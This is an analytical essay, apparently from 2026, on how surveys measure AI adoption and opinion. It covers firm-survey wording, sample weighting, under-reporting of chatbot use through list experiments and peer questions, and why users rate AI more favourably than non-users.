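Surveys of workers find that Americans use AI on the job more than Europeans do, while surveys of firms find more adoption in Europe. The St. Louis Fed attributes most of this reversal to the questions in the firm surveys. European firms are shown a list of eight technologies, such as speech recognition and text generation, and asked whether they use any of them for any business purpose. Until late 2025, American firms were asked only about using AI to produce goods or services. Among EU firms that use AI, 21% use it in production and 35% in marketing and sales.

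About 7% of American firms used AI in production in early 2025, compared with an EU average of about 4%. Only Austria and Sweden had higher rates than the United States. Across European countries, the share of firms using AI for any purpose averages five times the share using it in production. If the same pattern held in the United States, a predicted 34% of American firms would use AI for any purpose, about the same as in the Netherlands.

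When the Census Bureau then asked the broader question, it got 17%, half the prediction. That prediction was for early 2025. By October the share of firms using AI in production had reached 10%, which implies 45% on the broader question and makes the gap larger. Leaving out firms with fewer than ten employees, as the European survey does, hardly changes the American figure. A more likely explanation is that the European survey lists specific technologies. A manager who answers no to a general question about AI may say yes to speech recognition, and two special rounds of the American survey that asked about more technologies and more business functions found higher adoption.

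The change of wording shows that narrow questions miss many firms that use AI. But the claim that American firms lead European ones depends on an extrapolation that has already failed one test. Five times the EU's 4% is about 20%, which would put American firms near the European average on the broad question.

### Who answers

The figures from Pew, NORC and Epoch AI come from probability-based panels. Opt-in samples instead draw on people who signed up to answer surveys online, often for small rewards. The pollster sets quotas, such as a certain number of women under 30 and of men over 65, and stops accepting people from each group once its quota is full. The finished sample has the right mix of ages and sexes, but a 70-year-old who joins a survey website is probably more comfortable with software than most people that age. This difference matters more for questions about chatbots than for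 questions unrelated to technology.

Epoch AI has used both approaches. It says that for its 2025 polls it worked with Blue Rose Research, which adjusted the answers to represent registered voters. Since March 2026 it has used Ipsos's panel and weighted the answers to represent all adults.

Weighting gives more influence to people from groups that are underrepresented in a sample. Suppose half the population is under 50, but a sample of 1,000 has only 300 people under 50. If 60% of the younger group and 30% of the older group use chatbots, the unweighted answer is 39%. Each younger person gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.3, or 1.67, and each older person 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or 0.71. The weighted answer is 45%, which is correct if the people sampled from each group are typical of it.

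The correction costs precision, because the result now leans on a few heavily weighted people. Epoch AI measures the cost with a formula by the statistician Leslie Kish:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

Here wᵢ is the weight of respondent i, and n_eff is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted respondents who would give the same precision. In the example, the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to about 1,190, so n_eff is about 840. With equal weights it would be 1,000.

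The loss can be much larger. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed 652 people in June for a survey on AI and reports a design effect of 1.67. Dividing the number of interviews by the design effect gives an effective sample size of about 390, which raises the margin of error from 3.8 points to 5.0. The Ipsos poll of workers in July had a design effect of only 1.01. Readers comparing polls should also check the confidence level. Epoch AI's graphs show 90% intervals, which are about a sixth narrower than the usual 95% ones.

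Survey methods work least well for services with few users. Epoch AI (2026) found that the share of adults who had used Claude in the past week rose from 3.0% to 4.3% between early March and early April 2026. Only 50 to 90 respondents in each round had used it. The trend is just significant at the 5% level (p = 0.045, one-sided), but not after correcting for the ten services tested.

Careless respondents can also distort small estimates. To catch them, Epoch AI includes an invented service, Clarity AI, in its list. In the first March round, 25 people reported a paid subscription to Clarity AI and 44 reported one to Claude. Some may have been thinking of a real product with a similar name, but many were probably answering carelessly. Before analysing Claude's share, Epoch AI removed 25 of that round's 2,021 respondents, 17 from the next round and one from the third. Before delivering the data,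 Ipsos now removes anyone who selects Clarity AI.

The check works best on people who tick everything. Someone who ticks one name at random from a list of ten has a one-in-ten chance of picking the fake one, so the check misses most of these people. They barely affect ChatGPT's 31%, but could make up a noticeable part of the total for a service at 1%.

### The 2026 estimates side by side

Even surveys with nearly the same question can disagree about the trend. SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026) and Elon University's *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) both found that in May 2026, 65% of adults had used AI in the past week. SSRS reports that the figure was 52% in February 2026, but Rainie and Anderson report 52% for early 2025. Both can be right only if weekly use stayed flat for a year and then rose 13 points in three months, and neither Gallup nor the Real-Time Population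 Survey shows anything like that.

The highest figure comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology firms. *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI* (Wham, 2026) announced it in November. An asterisk marks this figure in the table.

| Estimate | What it counts | Sample | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75%* | Adults who have ever used generative AI | Morning Consult surveys, to November | Technology trade association (Wham) |
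| 65% | Adults who used a language model in the past week | US adults, May | Elon University (Rainie and Anderson) |
| 65% | Adults who used an AI platform in the past week | US adults, May | SSRS, which sells the data by subscription |
| 60% | Adults who have used AI to look up an answer | 1,082 adult citizens, April | YouGov |
| 51% | Adults who interact with any AI at least daily | 5,119 adults, probability panel, February | Pew Research Center |
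| 50% | Adults who used a listed AI service in the past week | 2,021 adults, probability panel, March | Epoch AI, through Ipsos |
| 50% | Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 23,717 employees, probability panel, February | Gallup |
| 49% | Adults who ever use a chatbot | 5,119 adults, probability panel, February | Pew Research Center |
| 45% | Workers who use generative AI for their jobs | Online survey, ages 18 to 64, second quarter | Real-Time Population Survey |
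| 30% | Adults who use generative AI every day | Morning Consult surveys, to November | Technology trade association (Wham) |
| 24% | Adults who use a chatbot at least daily | 5,119 adults, probability panel, February | Pew Research Center |
| 19% | Adults who use AI on at least six days a week | US adults, August | Epoch AI (Edelman) |
| 8% | Adults who used AI on at least six days of the past week | 2,021 adults, probability panel, March | Epoch AI, through Ipsos |

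The 75% includes everyone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and never went back, which is enough to explain why it is so high. The association does have an interest in a large number, and in the same announcement it tells policymakers that Americans should keep benefiting from innovation. But its figures for daily use (30%) and use at work (47%) are consistent with the independent surveys after several more months of growth.

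## Whether people report their own AI use accurately

A pollster can word a question well, put it to a good sample and still get wrong answers, because people don't always know or admit what they do. They may be embarrassed about using AI, misremember how they use it, misjudge when they would turn to it, or use it without noticing. The arithmetic is the same in each case. Suppose a share p of the population uses AI, a share d of the users say they don't, and a share c of the non-users say they do. The share of people who report using AI is then

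r = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)c

If 60% of people use AI, 15% of them deny it and 2% of the non-users claim to use it, the survey finds 52%.

Measuring d and c requires a record of what each respondent actually did, which AI researchers rarely have. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) gathers studies on other subjects that checked people's answers against such records. Among Ugandan businesses that had evaded tax, 85% denied it. Norwegians' answers about whether they had voted matched the official register 96% of the time, and most of the mismatches were non-voters who claimed to have voted. Errors that mostly favour the respectable answer suggest social desirability bias, the tendency to give survey answers that make the respondent look good.

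Bursztyn and colleagues trace the bias to three motives: fear of punishment, worry about what other people will think, and the wish to think well of oneself. A student who lets a chatbot write an essay may have all three. An anonymous online form can ease the first two, but the student still has to admit to themselves that a chatbot wrote the essay.

### Asking students about each other

In *Underreporting of AI Use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) looked for this bias by surveying 338 University of Chicago undergraduates in the winter of 2024–25. They used indirect questioning, which means asking people about a sensitive habit both in themselves and in their peers, because students can say that others use ChatGPT without embarrassment. About 60% said they used AI, and about 90% said their peers did. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas adds that the most common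 answer about the student's own use was zero to one day a week, while the typical answer about a peer was four to five days.

The two averages should agree because every respondent is also one of the peers, as the University of Chicago explains in its account of the study. If the share of students who use AI is p, students' reports about themselves average p − u, where u is under-reporting. Their reports about peers average p + m, where m is how much they overestimate their peers' use, so the gap is u + m. A 30-point gap would arise if 90% of students use AI and a third of those users deny it, or if 60% use AI, everyone is honest, and students think 90% of their peers use it.

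Imas believes the true figure is close to 90%, and he sees ChatGPT open on laptops all over the room when he teaches. He and his colleagues told 98 other undergraduates about the gap and asked them to explain it. The students mostly wrote about shame, and some said that admitting to AI use was like admitting to being lazy or unable to do the coursework.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the 98 students were guessing about other people's honesty, and if students misjudge their peers' habits, they may misjudge their candour too. According to The Hechinger Report, an education news organisation, the researchers suggest that students may overestimate their peers' AI use because it is so visible on campus, for example on open laptops. Students have also long overestimated how much their peers drink.

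The comparison may have a simpler problem. The Hechinger Report describes the 90% as the share of students who believed that *the average student* uses AI. If the question was worded that way, the figure doesn't estimate how many students use AI. On a campus where 60% do, the average student is a user, so every well-informed student should say yes, and the gap would be 40 points even if everyone answered accurately. This objection is weaker for the answers about days per week, which also differ widely.

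Researchers at a liberal arts college asked for a percentage instead, and found hardly any gap between students' own AI use and their estimates of their peers' use. According to *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), 474 students estimated on average that 64.5% of their peers regularly used generative AI for schoolwork, while 62.0% said they used it at least occasionally themselves. The gap would be wider if the questions matched, because regular use for schoolwork is a stricter standard than occasional use for any purpose. Groups that used AI more also gave higher estimates for everyone else, which suggests that students generalise from the people around them.

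Most of the 19 computing students interviewed for *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) hid their AI use from classmates and instructors, some by closing tabs or dimming the screen. Eight were comfortable telling close friends or people who openly used AI. This concealment makes shame a more plausible explanation for the Chicago gap, and it should also make students *underestimate* their peers' AI use. But hiding AI use in a lecture is different from lying about it on an anonymous form, and 19 interviews can't show how common either is.

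Bursztyn and colleagues describe a better version of the method, used in research on political opinions. Some respondents estimate how many other people *would say* they agree with a policy, and the rest estimate how many *truly* agree. If students answered the same pair of questions about AI use, a general tendency to overestimate would raise both figures and largely cancel out when one was subtracted from the other. The difference would be the under-reporting that students expect of one another, which is still a belief, but a more useful one.

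### Counting without confessing

A list experiment lets people admit to something without revealing it. The researcher randomly splits the sample, gives one half a list of harmless statements and the other half the same list plus a sensitive one, and asks everybody only *how many* of the statements are true of them. The estimated share of people to whom the sensitive statement applies is

p̂ = (average count with the sensitive item) − (average count without it)

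Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used this method with 1,386 Vietnamese undergraduates in May 2023. The harmless statements included having got an A in any subject and planning to take summer courses. The control group agreed with 1.821 statements on average. A group whose list also included having cheated with ChatGPT agreed with 2.058, so an estimated 23.7% had cheated this way. When the researchers asked the control group directly, only 9.6% admitted it.

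The harmless statements that give students this privacy also add noise, which makes the estimates less precise. The standard error of the 23.7% is 6.8 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 37%. A list experiment would need about 22,000 students to be as precise as the direct question was with 457. Results for subgroups are even less reliable. Nguyen and Goto put the share of cheats at about 33% among women in the later years of their degrees and 43 points lower among women in the earlier years, which would make it about minus 10%.

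List experiments also depend on people counting correctly. Bursztyn and colleagues found only two studies that had checked list estimates against what each person actually did, and in both a direct question was more accurate. In the Ugandan tax study, the rate of false confessions was about 18% with the list and 5% with a direct question, which the researchers attributed to misunderstanding. In a study of voter turnout, people seemed to give a plausible number without working through the list. A higher figure from a list may therefore come from confusion rather than honesty. The elaborate secrecy can also alert people that the topic is sensitive. People who don't admit a habit to themselves will leave it out of their count too.

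Nguyen and Goto ran a second list about *intending* to cheat with ChatGPT, and it gave almost the same figure as the direct question (21.6% and 22.5%). This is some evidence that miscounting alone didn't inflate the first list, because it should have inflated the second one too. The students may have had less to fear from admitting an intention, since their university fails students for cheating and expels those who do it again.

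Later studies raise another difficulty, because students can report cheating only if they know they are doing it. Igor Chirikov of UC Berkeley and his colleagues surveyed more than 95,000 students at 20 American research universities in the spring of 2024, using an indirect method, and found that at least 9% of those who used AI had cheated with it. Chirikov told Maya Kapoor (2026), who writes for the university, that the figure is conservative because students had to recognise that their use wasn't allowed. Philip Newton of Swansea University used a modified list experiment with British students and estimated that 22% had cheated in 2023/24, though the uses the students described weren't always clearly cheating.

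All three studies measured cheating, so the gaps they found can't be applied to polls that ask whether people use chatbots. Most adults have no reason to fear punishment for asking ChatGPT about a recipe.

### Memory

People may misreport their AI use even when they have nothing to hide. For *LLMs as Oracles*, Myra Cheng, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues used Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, to recruit 52 Americans who regularly asked ChatGPT or Claude about personal matters. The researchers described eight roles a chatbot can play in such conversations, arranged in pairs. For instance, it can make a decision for the user or lay out the options, and it can write a personal message from scratch or improve a draft. Participants ranked the roles by how often they had used them, then uploaded their chat histories, 140,834 messages in all. A language model sorted the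 messages into the same roles.

Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most common role. Blind guessing among eight roles would have got six or seven right.

Participants' mistakes tended to understate their reliance on the chatbot's judgment. As a group, they ranked having the chatbot decide for them third, but it came first in their histories. They ranked hearing different sides of a question without a verdict second, but it came second to last. Poor memory alone would produce errors in all directions, so pride probably plays a part, because people like to think they make up their own minds. One participant admitted feeling "a little gross" on seeing the results.

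Some of the mismatch may come from how the language model sorted the messages. It agreed with each of two human judges on about 73% of the messages they checked. Participants may also have understood the roles differently from the researchers. Still, 92% of participants agreed afterwards that the analysis reflected their use accurately. The researchers had asked about the past six months, but limiting the comparison to messages from that period made no difference. The sample is very selective. Of 932 people who started the survey, 139 qualified and 52 finished, and anyone with chats they didn't want to share had a reason to drop out.

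The study doesn't cover whether people know *how often* they use chatbots, which is what Pew and Gallup ask. One reason to doubt that they do is that the number of messages each participant sent roughly doubled every year. Anyone whose idea of their own habits is a year out of date would report about half their current use.

### Prediction

People also misjudge when they would use AI. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, wrote 24 tasks that anyone could finish unaided in under five minutes, such as adding 27 and 56, naming an Olympic medallist or writing a thank-you message. Half were easy versions and half were slightly harder ones. In their first study, 498 American adults each did four of these tasks, with a chatbot on the survey page just below the answer box. A separate sample did not do the tasks but said whether they would prefer to do each one alone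 or with an AI model.

| Tasks | Said they would use AI | Used AI |
|---|---|---|
| All | 33% | 47% |
| Easy versions | 20% | 38% |
| Harder versions | 46% | 57% |

On five of the tasks, an average of only 2.3% of people said they would want AI, but between 21% and 54% of the people who did the tasks used it. One of the five was adding 27 and 56.

Yu and colleagues compared two groups instead of asking the same people twice, because someone who has just said they would add two numbers unaided may do so to stay consistent. Comparing averages avoids this but can't show whose predictions were wrong. The 14-point gap is a net figure, so individual errors could be more common if some people predicted that they would use AI and then didn't. Some people also took part in both groups.

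Part of the gap comes from the study's setup rather than from people misjudging their own behavior. Participants who predicted their AI use had to imagine a chatbot, while those who did the tasks had one on the page. Sending it a single prompt counted as using AI, even if the participant was only curious or wanted to check an answer. Paid survey-takers also gain little by doing sums in their heads. At home, a person who wants help with 27 plus 56 would have to open another window, and many wouldn't bother.

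But software makers are putting AI next to the box where people type, so the experiment may resemble ordinary life more closely each year. This trend is also a reason to treat forecasts with caution. Most of the non-users in Pew's survey didn't expect to start using chatbots within a year, but some of them will probably end up using one that comes with software they already have.

### AI that people don't notice

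People can't report AI use they haven't noticed, even anonymously. The clearest case is the AI summaries above search results. Pew found that 60% of adults read them, but Ipsos's figures imply that only about 10% of adults had seen one on Google and also counted themselves as Gemini users. The questions differ, since Pew set no time limit and covered every search engine, but the gap suggests that most people who read AI summaries don't think of it as using Gemini.

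Someone who reads AI search summaries answers correctly if they tell Pew that they never use a chatbot, but incorrectly if they say that they never use AI. Pew's 60% counts only people who noticed the AI label, so it leaves out anyone who read a summary and took it for an ordinary search result.

Writing software also makes it harder to tell what counts as using AI. Chirikov points out that grammar tools now let students have AI rewrite a whole piece with one click. A student who accepts a corrected comma, then a smoother sentence, then a new paragraph may never feel that they are using AI. Someone could also make the opposite mistake and count an ordinary spelling check as AI, but this seems likely to be rarer.

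### Suspecting other people

The Chicago students thought that AI use was everywhere. People reading their email hardly consider it. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, showed 647 Americans an email in one of four imagined situations, some personal and some professional, and asked for their impression of the sender. Some readers learned that the sender had written it alone, and some that AI had generated it. Others learned only that AI might have been involved, and the rest heard nothing about AI. Zhu and Molnar reasoned that a reader who is unsure should form an impression somewhere in between:

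I_U = p_H · I_H + p_AI · I_AI

I_H is the impression of someone known to have written the message themselves, I_AI is the impression of someone known to have used AI, and p_H and p_AI are the probabilities the reader gives to each case. If readers rate the person who wrote the message 6 out of 7 and the AI user 4, a reader who thinks the two cases equally likely should give a rating of 5.

Readers thought much less of senders they knew had used AI. Readers who were told nothing about AI rated the sender almost exactly as if the message were human-written, so their p_AI in the formula was close to zero. Even readers who had just been told that AI might be involved rated senders too generously. Yet 46% of the participants had themselves used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks. The share of messages that come from AI could be lower, since someone may use it for one email in fifty,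 but the right degree of suspicion is certainly above zero.

These readers and the Chicago students probably differ because of what prompted their answers. People asked how many others use AI think of everyone they have seen using it, while people shown an email think about that email. Beliefs about other people's use are therefore a poor way to check self-reports unless the researcher knows what prompted those beliefs.

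These results also explain why people keep quiet about using AI. Senders get full credit for a message if they don't mention AI, but lose a good deal of that credit if they admit to using it. The software company Atlassian found much the same at work in spring 2026, when it had 961 American knowledge workers judge the same email summarising a business proposal. It reports that people who are honest about using AI get labelled as lazy.

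### Which way the error runs

Stigma is strongest in education, where people almost certainly underreport their AI use. For AI use in general, the evidence is compatible with underreporting of anywhere from a few percentage points to about 30. A direct question about cheating may miss more than half of the cases. Pew's figures on using chatbots for emotional support and companionship are probably too low as well, because people may not want to admit to either, even to themselves.

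Workers have reasons both to hide their AI use and to exaggerate it. Fortune (2025) reports a survey of over 1,000 American workers by WalkMe, a software company, in which 48.8% of workers and 53.4% of top executives admitted to hiding their AI use at work to avoid judgement. But many employers now want their staff to use AI, and Imas expects workers in such firms to overstate their use. Omni Calculator, a company that makes online calculators, found in a survey that about 10% of workers had told someone at work that they used AI for a task they had done themselves. Team leads were four times as likely as individual contributors to have done so once or twice (16% against 4%). Both surveys come from companies rather than independent researchers, and both concern what people tell colleagues. A worker has less reason to pretend to Gallup than to a boss, so an employer's own staff survey should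 be the least reliable source. Indirect questioning could help here, because workers who over-claim would report more use for themselves than for their colleagues, the reverse of the usual gap.

Even if people misreport at the same rates, the survey error can change direction as AI spreads. Suppose 10% of users always deny using AI and 10% of non-users always claim to use it. When 40% of workers use AI, false claims outnumber false denials and a survey shows 42%. When 80% use it, the survey shows 74%, so a 40-point rise in use appears as a 32-point rise.

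Students will probably become more honest about their AI use, however. Imas expects the shame of using AI to fade within a few years, as it did for calculators, once teachers decide where AI belongs in a course. Students who had already been using it would then start to say so, and surveys would show a rise in use that had happened earlier.

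## Opinions of AI among people who use it and people who do not

In February 2026, when about half of American adults used chatbots, Gottfried and colleagues found that 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years and 40% expected a negative one. Another 31% expected equal amounts of good and bad, and 13% weren't sure. People were a little more hopeful about AI's effect on them personally, with 23% expecting it to be positive and 31% negative.

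Most people who expect AI to be bad for the United States use it. In June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked a probability-based panel about AI's impact on the country over the next ten years, and split the answers by how often people had used AI in the past month. Multiplying each group's size by its share of pessimists shows that 28% of all adults had used AI that month and expected it to be bad for the country, while 11% expected harm and hadn't used it.

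### How much the wording matters

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, Our World in Data, 2026) compares five American surveys with random samples and finds more negative answers than positive ones in every survey, though the margin varies a great deal. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned, and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers whether AI does more good or more harm. Both surveys offer a middle answer. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) report only the two opposing answers.

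| Question | Good | Middle answer | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on society over 20 years (Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026) | 16% | 31% | 40% |
| AI's impact on you personally over 20 years (Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026) | 23% | 27% | 31% |
| More excited or more concerned (Pew Research Center, June 2026) | 9% | 37% | 52% |
| More good or more harm (Gallup, May 2026) | 9% | 52% | 39% |
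| AI's impact on the US over 10 years (Annenberg Public Policy Center, summer 2026) | 18% | 35% | 39% |
| AI will make society better or worse over 20 years (NORC, November 2025) | 37% | 9% | 54% |
| More good or more harm in your day-to-day life (Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026) | 34% | none | 53% |
| Good or bad for society (ABC News, October 2026) | 42% | none | 57% |
| Good or bad for you personally (ABC News, October 2026) | 50% | none | 49% |

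The first row and the ABC News question about society differ in whether they offer a middle answer. Without one, the positive share is 26 points higher and the negative share 17 points higher. If the two samples held similar views, people in the middle lean slightly towards "good" when they have to choose. The questions and months differ, so this is a rough inference, but it means that "16% against 40%" makes the public look more lopsided than it is. Few people choose NORC's middle answer, that AI won't make much difference, because someone who expects both large benefits and large harms has no reason to choose it.

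Strong opinions of AI are mostly negative, regardless of how pollsters word the question. In the ABC News poll, 17% said AI was extremely bad for society and 2% said it was extremely good.

The trend is less clear. In Pew's surveys, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% the next summer, and it was still 52% in June 2026. In Gallup's, the share who think AI does more harm than good fell to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39%, about the same as in 2023. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports a dramatic drop in AI's favourability between December 2025 and September 2026, while Quinnipiac's figures hardly changed between March and September. Overall, opinion got much worse in the months after ChatGPT's release and has since stayed negative and fairly stable, though some surveys found a further fall this year.

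### Users, non-users and the young

People who use AI more think better of it. In NORC's November 2025 survey, 66% of those who used AI daily in their personal lives thought it would make society better, compared with 50% of weekly users, 30% of occasional users and 19% of people who never used it. Annenberg found the same pattern, but the shares who expected good from AI were much lower: 29% of heavy users (those who had used it many times or almost every day in the past month), 14% of light users and 9% of non-users. The same share of heavy users, 29%, expected harm.

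Groups that use chatbots more are usually more hopeful about AI. Asian Americans use them most, at 70%, and are the only ethnic group in Pew's survey in which more people expect AI to be good for them than bad (41% against 20%). Use and hope both rise with income, but they don't rise together with age.

| Group | Use chatbots | Good for society | Bad for society | Good for them | Bad for them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
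| Ages 18 to 29 | 66% | 14% | 48% | 20% | 37% |
| Ages 30 to 49 | 61% | 17% | 39% | 26% | 30% |
| Ages 50 to 64 | 42% | 18% | 38% | 24% | 28% |
| Ages 65 and over | 23% | 15% | 35% | 17% | 28% |
| Lower income | 41% | 14% | 40% | 17% | 32% |
| Middle income | 49% | 16% | 42% | 22% | 32% |
| Upper income | 66% | 23% | 33% | 34% | 24% |

Adults under 30 use chatbots most and are the most negative about AI's effects on society and on themselves. The oldest adults are less sure but not really more hopeful, with 21% giving no view on the effect on society, compared with 8% of the youngest. Among people who took a side on that question, about 70% in each of the three older groups were negative, compared with 77% of those under 30.

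Users can be more optimistic than non-users even though the age group with the most users is the most pessimistic, because young users can be less optimistic than older users. Suppose 20% of young users and 5% of young non-users are optimists, compared with 30% of users and 10% of non-users over 65. Given how many people in each age group use AI, about 15% of each group would be optimists, which is close to what Pew found.

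Other surveys mostly agree that young people are especially negative about AI. In the ABC News poll, 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. In Gallup's polls, the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who see more harm than good in AI rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. NORC is a partial exception, since its most negative group was aged 30 to 44 (64%, against 52% of under-30s). By contrast, Napolitan News Service (2025) found that voters aged 18 to 34 were the most optimistic. However, polls of young adults can easily be wrong. Roser cites an opt-in poll in which one in five American adults under 30 said they believed the Holocaust was a myth. Pew put the same question to a random sample, and only 3% of that age group agreed.

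Young people's pessimism doesn't seem to come from expecting unusually heavy job losses. CBS News found in May 2026 that younger people were somewhat less likely than older people to expect fewer jobs. Gallup found a similar pattern, with 75% of people under 30 and 84% of those aged 45 to 59 expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs.

### The experts

Pew Research Center's *How the US Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares the views of the American public with those of people whose work or research is in AI. It found that 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. The gap was wider on personal benefit, with 76% of the experts and 24% of the public expecting AI to benefit them.

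Experts know more about AI than the public does, but they also earn their living from it, and people who think a technology is harmful are less likely to make a career of it. The experts' optimism therefore can't show what a better-informed public would think. Both experts and the public wanted more personal control over AI and thought regulation was likely to fall short.

The experts and the public disagreed about how often Americans interact with AI. While 79% of the experts thought Americans do so several times a day or more, only 27% of the public said they did, rising to 36% by February 2026. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the experts were describing other people and the public were describing themselves. But if the experts are roughly right, most people who judge AI's effect on their lives overlook much of the AI they encounter, probably including useful but boring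 kinds such as spam filters.

### Why people use a technology they distrust

Many people use AI even though they expect it to do harm, and users think better of it than non-users do. An explanation of one of these facts may not explain the other.

The simplest explanation is that the questions cover different things, such as a person's own tasks and the whole country. If so, the same people should be more favorable about AI's effect on their own tasks than about its effect on society, and users should be no more hopeful than non-users about things they learn little about by using a chatbot.

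Three in ten adults told Pew Research Center that chatbots help their productivity, and 5% said chatbots hurt it. About 20% said chatbots help their own creativity, and 11% said they hurt it. Yet in Pew's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), 53% expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, and 16% expected it to make them better. In Balara (2025), *Fox News Poll*, half of voters considered AI a good thing in day-to-day life, but only 37% considered it good for society.

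Annenberg's thirteen questions about particular areas can be used to compare users with non-users. Four of them follow, the last from its February and March wave.

| Expected effect of AI over ten years | Heavy users: good | Heavy users: bad | Non-users: good | Non-users: bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal privacy and data security | 7% | 69% | 6% | 68% |
| Employment and jobs | 16% | 57% | 7% | 58% |
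| Education and skills | 44% | 31% | 14% | 49% |
| Medical research | 72% | 10% | 31% | 27% |

Heavy users are much more hopeful than non-users about AI's effect on education, perhaps because they have learned something from a chatbot themselves. They are just as likely as non-users to expect AI to harm privacy and jobs, which suggests that their hope about education doesn't come from a general fondness for AI. Personal experience explains their views on medical research less well, because hardly anyone sees AI's effects there firsthand.

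"AI" also means more than chatbots to most people. When Pew asked what kind of AI first came to mind, 29% named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction. In the ABC News poll, a third of Americans saw a high risk that AI will lead to human extinction, but that doesn't show what they think of a tool for rewriting emails.

Democrats and Republicans use chatbots at about the same rate (50% and 49%), but in the ABC News poll 63% of Democrats called AI bad for society, compared with 47% of Republicans. Between 2024 and 2026 the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74%, while the Republican share fell from 70% to 61%. Poll answers about AI probably depend partly on what people think of whoever is in charge of it.

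### Which comes first, liking it or using it

The gap in opinion between users and non-users could arise because people who like AI choose to use it, or because using it changes their minds. In the first case, optimists should start using chatbots earlier than pessimists and their opinions shouldn't change much afterwards, whereas in the second, opinions should shift after people start. A survey that asks everyone only once would find the same gap either way. NORC interprets its figures as a sign that familiarity builds confidence, but they would look the same if familiarity had no effect and sceptics didn't use AI.

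Some evidence suggests that non-users choose not to use chatbots. Six in ten gave lack of interest as a major reason, more than cited worries about privacy or accuracy. Fewer than one in five cited fear of other people's judgement.

The national trend is also evidence against the idea that using AI makes people much more favourable towards it. Annenberg's heavy users are 20 points more likely than its non-users to be optimists. Between summer 2023 and early 2026 the share of adults using ChatGPT rose by 26 points, so if use caused the whole gap, the share of optimists should have grown by about 5 points (0.26 × 20). But Pew's share of people more excited than concerned went from 10% to 9%. Use could still explain the gap between heavy users and non-users if most newcomers are light users, who differ from non-users by only 5 points in Annenberg's data, or if a run of bad news cancelled out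 the effect.

Using AI could also put people off it. Gallup found that the share of Americans who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026, and that the share who saw it as harmful rose too. Rainie and Anderson's survey at Elon University suggests a reason, since 51% of language model users said they feel lazy, or feel that they are taking shortcuts, at least some of the time, and 39% said they are becoming too dependent on the answers. People under 30 may feel this most. In Pew's survey, 25% of them said that chatbots help their creativity and 20% said that chatbots hurt it, a much closer split than among older people.

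Only a study that follows the same people over time can show whether opinion changes after use begins. Annenberg comes closest, having interviewed the same 1,241 people in February–March and June–July 2026. Their average opinion of AI's impact barely changed. The share expecting harm fell by 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval from a fall of 5.1 to a rise of 2.3).

The gap between the groups widened between the two waves, as the share expecting harm rose from 46% to 54% among non-users and fell from 34% to 29% among heavy users. Over the same months, non-users grew from 16% to 21% of adults and heavy users shrank from 38% to 34%. If lukewarm users cut back and disappointed users stopped, the gap would widen even if nobody's opinion changed, because people would carry their opinions from one group into another. The change could also be due to chance, since each wave included only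 about 200 to 250 non-users and each of their figures has a margin of error of eight or nine points. Annenberg's tables give the average change for everyone, but not for people who started or stopped using AI, which would be the most useful figure here.

A randomised trial would be better still. Researchers would give a chatbot subscription and some training to a random half of a group of non-users, then ask both halves for their opinions of AI six months later. Most randomised trials of AI have measured the speed and quality of people's work, not their opinions of AI's effect on society.

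### Harm to other people, and later

Ruth drafts customer letters with a chatbot, and her son has lost commissions to image generators. She has no reason to stop using the chatbot, because she would lose twelve minutes a day and her son would gain no commissions. Similarly, each driver gains from using a car, and one driver staying at home makes no difference to the traffic. On this account, people can use AI eagerly and sincerely fear it because the user benefits today, while the harm comes later or to somebody else.

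The account predicts that people worry more about others than about themselves, and on jobs they do. Annenberg found that 58% of adults expected AI to be bad for employment, but only 29% of adults, or about 41% of workers, were worried about losing their own job or hours. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found the same pattern a year earlier: Americans expected AI to cost jobs, but workers didn't expect to lose theirs. Rainie and Anderson found that 55% of adults lacked confidence in other people's ability to keep thinking critically as AI spreads.

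This explanation also predicts that people with the most years ahead of them should be the most pessimistic, which fits the age pattern better than the other explanations do. A 22-year-old will spend the 20 years Pew asks about building a career, while a 70-year-old will probably be retired for all of them. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), which used a very large opt-in sample, found that 27% of workers aged 18 to 24 expect AI to have only a negative impact on their job within five years, against about 15% of those aged 25 to 64.

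Annenberg's figures on job worries fit less well. People aged 30 to 49 were the most worried (44%), while only 29% of those under 30 were worried. Users also don't think that all the harm falls on others, since they complain about their own laziness. Deferred harm can't explain why heavy users are more hopeful than non-users, because both groups face the same future.

The different questions and the deferred harm together explain most of why people use AI despite distrusting it. Much of the gap in opinion between users and non-users probably exists because people who already like AI are more likely to use it. We don't yet know whether using AI changes people's opinion of it, or in which direction.

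### What a user's good opinion is worth

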